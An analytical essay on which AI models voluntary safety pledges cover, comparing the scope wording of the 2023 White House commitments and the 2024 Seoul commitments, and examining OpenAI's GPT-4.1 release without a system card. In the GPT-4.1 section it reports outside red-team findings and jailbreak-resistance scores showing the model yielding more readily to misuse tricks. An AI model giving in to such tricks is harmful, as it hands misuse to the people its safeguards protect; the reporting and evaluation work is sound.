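# Which AI models voluntary safety pledges cover, and which they leave out

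## How a pledge defines the models it covers

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by companies about how they will build and release AI, often made jointly and at a government's invitation. A company might promise to protect its models from theft, or to red-team them, which means attacking them before release to find dangerous behaviour. Many of these promises apply only to some of a company's models. The scope clause, which sets this limit, can matter more than the promises themselves. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), a set of commitments by several leading companies, limited its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model already released at the time.

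A model is the trained core of an AI product. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a particular way. Training on data changes these numbers until the model performs well. The paper uses "system" for what surrounds the model, such as the interface through which other software reaches it, but notes that there is no common rule for separating the two. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4 is one of the models it has used. A deployed system is a model, or a product built on one, that people can use now, whatever its age or size. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

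Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25.

"Frontier" has the least settled meaning of these words. Loosely, it means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it in about that sense. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no agreed definition, and one of the competing views it lists is that the term is hype. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon keeps that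 ability after better models appear, so it remains a frontier model under the 2023 definition even when it is no longer among the most capable.

### Why limit a pledge at all

The usual argument for a threshold is that it keeps obligations proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares AI thresholds with older ones in American law. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the Fair Labor Standards Act's threshold for record-keeping duties, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a cheap, crude filter that removes the many models very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, which saves developers and regulators money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that people understand the most capable systems least, because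 those systems are new, and that fixing a fault in such a model also fixes it for every product built on that model.

Defining the covered models too broadly or too narrowly causes problems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls an overly broad definition a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk, while an overly narrow one leaves out risky systems that the rules are meant to cover. This argument is mostly about laws. In a voluntary pledge, the companies' own interests probably also affect the definition, because they have a say in the wording and a narrow definition commits them to less.

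### Five choices in a scope clause

Drafters first have to decide what kind of model a pledge covers. The White House pledge of July 2023 covers generative models, which produce text, images or other content, so it excludes a model that only scores loan applications. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), initially signed by sixteen companies and reproduced in the policy database AGORA, apply to "general-purpose" models and systems. They leave out specialised models, some of which may be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data could have hazardous abilities in one field and still score poorly on general tests. For this reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts leading models in specialised domains as frontier AI, along with the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models. Defining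 coverage by model may also become difficult. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility of models whose weights change constantly as they learn, which would leave no single finished version to check against a pledge's definition.

A pledge can define the models it covers by compute, measured ability or someone's overall judgement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests considering when the value of any such criterion becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Training compute does well on all three. A developer estimates it before training begins, if only to set a budget, and the owner of the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model.

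Training compute is only loosely connected to harm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks a model's error in training, error tracks ability, and ability tracks risk, each imperfectly. Better algorithms weaken the connection every year, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute, which adjusts the count upward for better algorithms and data, follows ability more closely but is much harder to measure. Developers can also increase a model's ability after training by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds ignore this, and illustrates the gap with an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. A threshold of 10^25 would cover only the first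 model.

Measured ability is closer to what people fear, but it can't be known until there is a model to test, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. A developer might also adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to stay under the threshold. Judging whether a model is "overall more powerful" requires no test, but people can reasonably disagree about a model that is better than its rival at programming and worse at medicine. The California report adds the number of users as a criterion, which would cover an old or cheap model that millions of people rely on. However, the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

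The third choice is the reference point, the thing a model has to beat. There are four main types:

- A fixed reference point is the best models on one date, and it does not change afterwards.
- A moving reference point is the best models at the time each new model appears.
- An own-company reference point is the best model of the company making the pledge. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version of the pledge, uses this one.
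- An absolute threshold is a number, such as 10^25 operations, whatever other models exist.

Fixed, absolute thresholds cover more models as the field advances. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that pace, a developer whose training runs use a tenth of the threshold compute will cross it in about twenty months. A moving threshold can keep the number of covered models roughly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 models in the coming years, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. However, a developer cannot tell from its own model alone whether the promises apply, because that also depends on its rivals' models.

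A drafter must also decide whether a model has to exceed the threshold or only match it. The July 2023 pledge covers only models "more powerful" than the frontier, whereas the Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced. If the first wording were applied to a frontier that moved as new models came out, a company that always followed closely and never led would have no obligations. A time lag is one remedy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* includes one in the industry body's membership test, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A close follower passes that test. Brundage and colleagues use a similar one-year lag but concede that very few systems would qualify if progress slowed.

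The last choice is which event triggers the duty, such as training, a new release, or a model's continued use. In the 2023 White House pledges, the companies promised red-teaming for "major public releases of new models within scope", so the promise does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Signatories in Seoul agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A promise tied only to release also does not cover later changes. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers keep attaching new tools to their systems and selling them in new forms, so a single assessment before deployment soon goes out of date.

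A pledge has to define the models it covers by something developers can measure before they need to act on its commitments. As the California report notes, nobody can expect a developer to take special care over training data if the developer learns only after release that its model is covered.

### Who applies the clause

The 2023 White House texts appoint no one to decide whether a particular model is covered, so in practice each company decides for its own models. The California report warns against this, citing earlier AI policy in New York that left regulated firms to decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance", where outsiders could not tell whether a firm was out of scope or ignoring the rule.

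An outside body can instead decide which models are covered. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency determines the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", making it eligible for voluntary government review. The choice of yardstick also affects whether outsiders can check the decision. An outsider with access can rerun a test of hacking ability, but has no equivalent way to check a company's view that its new model is not "overall more powerful".

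### Scope thresholds and capability thresholds

The word "threshold" has two meanings in AI policy. A scope threshold is the level of computing power or ability a model must reach before a pledge applies to it. A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model shows it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, while regulators have mostly used training compute as a stand-in for ability.

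Heim and Koessler recommend first using a compute threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models against capability thresholds to decide what the developer must do about each one. The Seoul commitments have the same two stages. Their definition of frontier AI determines which models are covered, and each company then sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot bring the model's risks below those thresholds.

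A model can therefore pass the scope threshold, fall short of every capability threshold and need no extra safeguards. A more worrying case is a model that has a dangerous ability but sits outside the scope clause, because the pledge then gives nobody a reason to look for that ability. Drafters could close this gap by making dangerous ability the test of scope, as Anderljung and colleagues do in their definition, but a company would then have to run the dangerous-capability tests to find out whether it had promised to run them. Their phrase "could have dangerous capabilities" eases the problem a little, but it also makes the scope less precise.

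### Six models and four wordings

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording alone affects which models a pledge covers. Suppose a single score could rate every model, so there is no dispute about how to measure them. When companies A and B sign a pledge, A has a model rated 100 and B has one rated 80. They then release four more in this order: B's model rated 90, A's rated 120, a cheap model from A rated 70, and B's rated 120. All six stay in service. The first three wordings below apply to new releases, and the fourth applies to every model in service.

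| Model | Above 100 | Above the best released so far | Above the company's own best | Above 85, everything in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 100 (at signing) | no | no | no | yes |
| B's 80 (at signing) | no | no | no | no |
| B's 90 | no | no | yes | yes |
| A's 120 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A's 70 | no | no | no | no |
| B's 120 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Models covered | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

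The models, their scores and their order are the same in every column. The second wording leaves out B's model that scored 120 only because it ties with A's. If B had released first, A's model would be left out instead. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would include both and raise the count from one to two. The own-company wording oddly covers B's model that scored 90 but not A's stronger model, which scored 100. The wording in the last column is broad partly because its trigger isn't limited to new releases. With that limit, the same threshold of 85 would cover three models instead of four.

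None of the four wordings covers company B's model rated 80 or company A's cheap model rated 70, however many people use those models. If a dangerous ability appeared at a rating of 75, B's model would have it, and neither company would have promised to check for it.

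## The White House pledges of July and September 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven American companies had agreed to a common list of promises about AI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* divides them into four tech giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three AI labs (Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second round on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This group was more mixed, with Adobe and Stability AI making image generators and Nvidia mainly selling chips. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

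Neither of the 2023 texts has an expiry date. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. An October 2023 executive order on AI built on the pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government later rescinded that order but did not undo the pledges.

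### Two scope clauses, eight promises

Where the July commitments "mention particular models", the scope clause limits them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than "any currently released models". It lists five of those released models: GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Titan from Amazon. The September clause instead covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the promise.

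The July clause covers a new text model only if it beats every released model, so the strongest of them sets the threshold. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took this to be GPT-4 in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). If he was right, naming Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan made no difference to what the pledge covered. The mention of DALL-E 2 does matter, because it suggests that image generators have a frontier of their own. The clause names no model for sound or video, although one of the promises is about marking AI-generated audio. It's unclear what a new voice-cloning model would have to beat to be covered.

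The clause affects only promises about particular models, so its effect depends on each promise's wording. The eight promises are the same in both texts, except that the September version adds a few qualifications.

| Promise | Models it applies to | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | new models "within scope" | major public releases only |
| 2. Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | no particular models | none |
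| 3. Protecting model weights from theft | models "in scope" | unreleased weights only |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | systems "within scope" | none |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | public systems "within scope" | only systems introduced after the company has a marking method |
| 6. Publishing reports on abilities and limitations | new models "within scope" | significant public releases only |
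| 7. Research on societal risks | no particular models | none |
| 8. Using AI on society's greatest challenges | no particular models | none |

For promises 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the July clause exempts every model that was already on the market, so OpenAI did not promise to red-team GPT-4, report on its limitations, reward people for finding its flaws or guard its weights. The weights are the strangest omission, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without releasing them, which made them the sort of asset that the third promise describes. OpenAI had commercial reasons to protect them, but the pledge added no commitment to do so.

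Parts of these five promises extend beyond the models "within scope". The red-teaming promise also commits companies to safety research, including on how AI systems reach their decisions. A company can meet the fourth promise by adding "AI systems" to a bug bounty programme it already runs, and the part of the promise that allows this does not contain the words "within scope".

The promise on marking content is the narrowest. It covers only in-scope systems that are open to the public and newer than the company's marking method, so a company that is slow to develop a method delays its obligation. The promise excludes text, the default voices of AI assistants, and any audio or images that people can easily tell from reality. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, called the omission of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text.

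Promises 2, 7 and 8 exempt no models because they are about a company's general activities, so they did little directly for someone using GPT-4 in August 2023. Promise 2, on information sharing, is a partial exception, because it covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a trick that works on a new model may also work on an old one. The emphasis is still on frontier AI. Promise 2 refers to shared standards for "frontier AI safety", and promise 8 to developing "frontier AI systems" that can help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

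Both public fact sheets made the pledges sound broader than they were, committing the companies to security testing of "their AI systems before their release" without limiting which systems. The scope clause was in a separate document, but specialists noticed it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises applied only to the next generation of generative models. Ee and O’Brien thought the explicit focus on frontier models was a notable feature of the announcement.

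### Fist's criticism and his reply to it

Fist made his criticism on July 24, 2023, three days after the announcement. He supported a focus on frontier models but pointed out that the pledges would not apply to any system as capable as GPT-4 or less so. He thought they would also miss narrower systems, which lack GPT-4's breadth, and that regulating those would be important too.

As an example of the danger, Withers cited in the same commentary researchers who had "inverted" a generative AI tool for discovering medicines, so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. A tool like this produces new content, so it might count as a generative model, but it would not be "overall more powerful" than GPT-4.

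Fist also defended the limited scope. Very few companies could build frontier systems in 2023, and the seven signatories included most of them. Far more could build narrow systems, and he thought it would be "near impossible" to get voluntary commitments from all the relevant ones.

This is a good reason not to expect a pledge from every maker of narrow systems, but it doesn't explain why the seven companies that signed exempted their own. Google could have promised to red-team its specialised biology models without waiting for hundreds of smaller developers to do the same. It also doesn't explain the exemption for older general-purpose models, since the companies that made GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 all signed. A better defence of that exemption might be that these models were already on sale, but that would only justify exempting them from the promise to test models before release. Companies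 can still pay outsiders to find flaws in a model after its release, and they can still protect its weights.

Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so the clause excluded it from Meta's promises on red-teaming and public reports. Meta released this open-weight model in the same week that it signed the pledge, and CNAS's Paul Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one variant was online within a day. His complaint was about a different gap, though. In the fact sheet, companies agree to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which leaves a company free to publish the weights of even its strongest model. Scharre called this "a gaping hole", because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

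### When is "current"?

Both scope clauses use the word "current", and neither gives a date. It could mean the day the company signed, which would make the reference point fixed. It could also mean the day each new model comes out, which would make it a moving one. The two readings of the two clauses give four different rules:

| | "Current" means at signing | "Current" means when the new model appears |
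|---|---|---|
| July clause | every new model stronger than the best of July 2023 | only models stronger than everything released so far |
| September clause | every new model stronger than the company's best of September 2023 | only models stronger than the company's best so far |

Under the fixed reading of the July clause, the pledge covers more models as the field advances. Wang and colleagues list each signatory's flagship model at the end of 2024, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The first two were clearly stronger than the GPT-4 of July 2023, and Llama 3.3 probably was too, so the promises would apply to all three. By late 2026, almost any general-purpose text model from these companies would count, including small and cheap ones, because GPT-4's level is so far behind. The pledge would exclude only models that predate it and newer ones that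 still fall short of GPT-4.

Under the moving reading, Llama 3.3 is no longer covered, because OpenAI already had a stronger model on the market. Coverage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is debatable, since people rated it highly for programming while o1 did better at mathematics. The five promises would not apply to models close behind the leader, and the number of covered models would depend on how often the lead changed, which has little to do with how dangerous the models are.

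The drafters seem more likely to have meant the fixed reading. They named specific models that existed in July 2023 and described the frontier as whatever was "currently released". Davis Wright Tremaine's phrase about the next generation of models also fits this reading better. But the list of models follows an "e.g.", so it may only illustrate where the frontier stood that month. The pledge was also meant to last until regulation replaced it, and because it doesn't date "current", a reader in 2025 might naturally take the word to mean 2025.

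A second definition from the same week has a similar problem. On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, whose twelve-month membership test is discussed above. Its founding announcement defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, including the founders' own.

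### What September changed

The September clause mattered most for companies far behind the leaders. If Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had signed the July text, none of the five model-specific promises would have applied to its new models as long as they stayed below GPT-4. Under the September text, the promises applied to the next model that beat Cohere's own best, even if it was far behind OpenAI's. Without this change, most of the second-round signatories would have committed to very little.

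The ambiguity of "current" also matters less here, because a company's new flagship usually beats its old one and so is in scope on either reading. The readings differ mainly for smaller models. Suppose Cohere releases a large model in 2024 and a cheaper, weaker one a few months later. The cheaper model is out of scope if it is compared with the company's best model so far, but it may be in scope if it is compared with the company's best model of September 2023.

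The September wording may also have created a loophole. The July clause compares a model with others that companies have released, whereas the September clause compares it with the best one the company has "produced". A company could train a very strong model, keep it for internal use and sell a weaker version. If the threshold rises whenever the company produces a better model, the version on sale would be outside the scope clause. This probably wasn't a practical concern for the eight companies in 2023, but it would be for a leading lab that doesn't release its best models.

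Nothing in the September text replaces the July text for the first seven signatories, so the two pledges coexist, although Wang and colleagues' statement that the White House "modified the scope" could suggest a single pledge with an updated clause. If each company is bound by the text it signed, then Inflection, a start-up with no model among those named in July, had to meet a much higher threshold than Cohere before its promises took effect.

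The second text softened the promises in other ways. Its preamble says that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI, and that managing risk depends on what each system can do. The list of dangers for red-teaming, which ranges from biological weapons to models that copy themselves, now applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, but it also gives companies more room to decide that a danger isn't relevant.

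Using a company's own models as the reference point works poorly for companies that mostly don't train models. Scale AI offers Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama adapted for national security work, and the clause leaves open whether adapting a model counts as producing one. Wang and colleagues criticise the pledges for having companies in such different positions make the same promises. They recommend writing commitments either for individual companies or for a particular stage of the supply chain, as the White House did in its 2024 pledges against image-based sexual abuse.

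It isn't clear which clause applies to Apple. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that Apple "signed onto the voluntary commitments" of the earlier fifteen companies, but it doesn't identify or link to the July or September text. Apple's main models in 2024 were those behind Apple Intelligence, including one small enough to run on a phone. The July text would have covered them only if they beat GPT-4, which the phone model did not. The September text would have covered any later model that improved on Apple's own best. Apple probably signed the September text, since it was more recent and the White House had written it for companies that were not in the lead, but this is a guess.

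### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their promises. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on every one. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team used only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company with no published evidence for an indicator got a zero on it, even if it was keeping the promise in private, so the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct.

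The average score was about 53%, with small differences between the versions of the paper. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The July signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group in the conference version. The group with the higher bar for coverage did better, which suggests that the scope clause had little influence on the scores. The researchers' explanation is that the promises suited the July group's business better.

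Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship, which they defined as its most prominent or most capable model. They did this partly because the scope clause in the July text names several flagships and the one in the September text refers to each company's most advanced model. They also point out that many companies build most of their AI products on the flagship. Looking only at flagships was a reasonable way to keep the work manageable, but it means the study provides little information about the companies' other models, some of which the researchers accept may also be in scope.

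The pledges don't necessarily cover a company's flagship model either. Microsoft's entry is Phi-4, a small model designed to be cheap to run. Microsoft signed the July text, so its promises would cover Phi-4 only if the model was "overall more powerful" than GPT-4, which is doubtful. Google's entry is Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 well before the end of 2024. For Palantir and Scale AI, the researchers scored software platforms, because neither company was mainly a model developer.

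The conference version gives two different averages for the promise on the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The company-by-company tables in the longer version explain the difference. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each and two other companies earned one each, for a total of eight, or 16.7%. The tables also give Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer, which raises the total to eleven, or 22.9%. The lower figure is better because it matches the longer version's results section and the finding, in both versions, that eleven companies including Palantir scored zero. Palantir's published overall score of 36.7% also leaves out the three points.

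The question of how to score a promise that doesn't apply also arises for watermarking, which has the highest average score, 92%. Companies that make no audio or image models, including Anthropic, received all four points automatically. Companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Scale AI, however, got no automatic points for weight security, even though the researchers doubt that this promise makes sense for companies that largely don't develop models.

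If the scoring had followed the scope clauses strictly, many more indicators would have been inapplicable. Of the 30 indicators, 19 belong to the five promises that apply only to models within scope: three for red-teaming, three for weight security, two for reporting flaws, four for watermarking and seven for public reports. A company with no model in scope would have had almost no obligations to the public under those 19, so a fair test would have scored it only on the other 11. Apple's 13% could therefore reflect broken promises, limited public disclosure or mostly exempt models. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what text Apple signed.

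## The Seoul commitments and the dispute over GPT-4.1

On May 21, 2024, at the start of an AI summit in Seoul, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including nine that had already signed a White House pledge (all seven from July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM from the September round). The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu AI from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

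One paragraph of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, repeats the White House pledges, covering the same eight subjects in the same order, from red-teaming to helping with "the world's greatest challenges". The main new promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Each company has to explain in the framework how it chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and give examples of what would cross them. Companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

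In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks. He added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### What "match" adds

The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models or systems that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed ...". All references to models and systems in the text apply only to frontier ones.

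The word "match" extends the Seoul promises to existing models, which the July 2023 clause exempted. The promises therefore applied to the most advanced models of May 2024 from the first day. "Match" also covers close followers, so several companies can have frontier models at the same time.

This wording is somewhat vaguer than a test of whether one model beats another, because someone has to decide how close counts as a match. A model that scores one point below the leader on a test might match it, and a model ten points below probably doesn't, but the text gives no margin. It also doesn't specify that the most advanced models must be public, which the July clause did with "currently released", so it may share the September clause's loophole for companies that keep their best models for internal use.

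In another respect, the Seoul commitments were narrower than those of September 2023, which used a company's own best model as the reference point. Under the Seoul definition, Cohere's next flagship is out of scope unless it matches the industry's leaders. Cohere and IBM signed both documents, so their September promises still apply, but Samsung, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute signed only the Seoul text. It's possible that none of their models has ever met the Seoul definition. When *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed the published frameworks in early 2025, seven signatories had yet to publish one. Some of them could have argued that they had no frontier models for a framework to cover.

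The limit to general-purpose models also makes the scope of another promise unclear. Signatories promise to give users ways to recognise AI-generated audio and images, but a dedicated image generator can't perform "a wide variety of tasks" in the usual sense. On a strict reading, the promise covers images from a general-purpose chatbot but not from the specialised tools that produce many AI-generated images. However, the promise refers to content rather than models, so the limit to frontier models may not apply to it.

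### Whether a model leaves the scope when better ones appear

Like "current" in the White House clauses, "the most advanced models" has no date attached. If the standard is fixed at May 2024, the commitments would cover more models each year. If it moves over time, a model would have to match the best ones available at some later point, but the text doesn't specify whether that is the day of its release or every day it remains in use.

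The difference is large for a model such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a week before the summit. It was a frontier model that month by almost any definition. If its status depends on a comparison at release, it stays covered for as long as people use it. If the comparison continues, it stopped being covered at some point in the following year, when clearly better models came out, even though its own risks had not decreased.

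The rest of the text fits better with lasting coverage. Signatories agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the months or years when a model is still in service but no longer the best. The South Korean minister Lee Jong Ho described that lifecycle as "design, development, deployment and use". The companies also promise to keep monitoring whether their safeguards are adequate. If a model's coverage lapsed as soon as a rival overtook it, these promises would often expire within months, for reasons outside the company's control.

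This is only an inference, however. A company could reply that the definition is in the present tense, that the text covers "only" frontier models, and that "lifecycle" means the time a model spends at the frontier. Indefinite coverage would also be a burden if companies kept every model available forever, but they often don't. OpenAI switched off developer access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

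The promise to assess risks before and during training raises a different problem, because a company has to predict how capable its model will be and where the frontier will be when training ends. The cautious approach is to assume that any large training run is covered.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

The meaning of "frontier" became a practical issue in April 2025. On April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for developers to build into their own software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* has 28 rows of test results on mathematics, programming, long documents and other subjects, but none on safety. OpenAI also published no system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card.

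Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing what safety testing a company has done. He added that the commitments behind them are voluntary, so each company decides whether to publish a card for a given model. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, because more sophisticated models can pose greater risks.

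Woodside argues that a model more capable than GPT-4o deserves at least as much scrutiny as GPT-4o got, even if OpenAI has a stronger model. This argument depends on what the model can do, whereas OpenAI's depends on how it ranks against other models.

OpenAI's past practice didn't fit its explanation very well either. Two months earlier, it had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. TechCrunch reported that the first version of that card also said the model was not a frontier one, in a line that OpenAI deleted the same day. CyberScoop contrasted GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models, which had come with safety reports.

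Without a report from OpenAI, outsiders ran their own tests. SplxAI, a company that sells AI red-teaming, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, so its figure needs some caution. With a system card, people could have checked a result like this.

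In mid-May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users. At the same time, it launched its safety evaluations hub, a web page with test results for its models that it planned to update regularly. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, defended the earlier decision in a post on X that TechCrunch reported. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways of interacting with a model, and that it did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence. He concluded that its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

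Heidecke's argument is better than the spokesperson's. If OpenAI has tested a stronger model for dangerous abilities and decided it is safe to release, a weaker model of the same general kind probably adds little danger from those abilities. OpenAI's public table of results, *simple-evals*, also supports Heidecke's ranking of the models, with o3 scoring higher than GPT-4.1 on six of seven tests.

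o3 and its system card came out two days after GPT-4.1, so developers who started using GPT-4.1 on April 14 had no published results for the stronger model. Those results were available by the time Heidecke made his argument in May, which made it more convincing than it would have been on the day of the release.

A more serious problem is that we can infer little about a model's safeguards from its abilities. A weaker model may be easier to talk into doing things it should refuse, and the new hub had evidence of this. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which measures resistance to known tricks for getting around a model's safety training. OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini lists scores of 0.97 and 0.96 on a test of the same name. The two tests may not be identical, but the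 gap is too large to ignore. GPT-4.1 did much better on other tests in the hub, scoring 0.99 for refusing ordinary harmful requests and 0.96 against tricks that human testers had written.

A score of 0.23 doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, because a model that gives in easily may still be unable to provide anything very harmful. But developers deciding in April whether to use the model in their products would have wanted to know the score, and they could not have learned it from o3's results.

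The hub was only a partial substitute for a system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists the hub's subjects as hallucinations, harmful content, following instructions and attempted jailbreaks like those in StrongReject. The list does not include help with biological weapons or hacking, the risks that frontier pledges mainly exist to address. GPT-4.1 also got some outside scrutiny that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4.1 alongside GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini.

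### GPT-4.1 under each wording

OpenAI did not say which definition of "frontier" its spokesperson meant, but readers can use the company's own test results to check GPT-4.1 against the definitions in the pledges.

The fixed reading of the July 2023 clause compares GPT-4.1 with the best models of that month, probably meaning GPT-4. OpenAI's public table omits the original GPT-4 but includes a version from November 2023. GPT-4.1 scores higher than that version on four of six tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scores 66.3% and the older model 42.5%. It scores lower on a multilingual school mathematics test and a reading comprehension test, but OpenAI considers both saturated, meaning that recent models all do so well that small differences aren't very informative. GPT-4.1 is therefore in scope. GPT-4.1 mini probably is too, because it scores higher on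 five of the six tests, but nano does so on only two, so its inclusion is doubtful.

If the reference point moves, GPT-4.1 has to beat everything released by April 14, 2025. The launch page compares it with five of OpenAI's earlier models. Leaving aside GPT-4o mini, the weakest of them, a count of every row in which both models have a score gives the following totals:

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Ahead | Behind | Tied |
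|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| o1 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 | 16 | 1 |

This count is crude because it treats every test as equally important and a few of the rows overlap. But it is enough to show that GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o and was not "overall more powerful" than o1 or GPT-4.5. On a difficult high-school mathematics contest, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% and o1 scored 74.3%.

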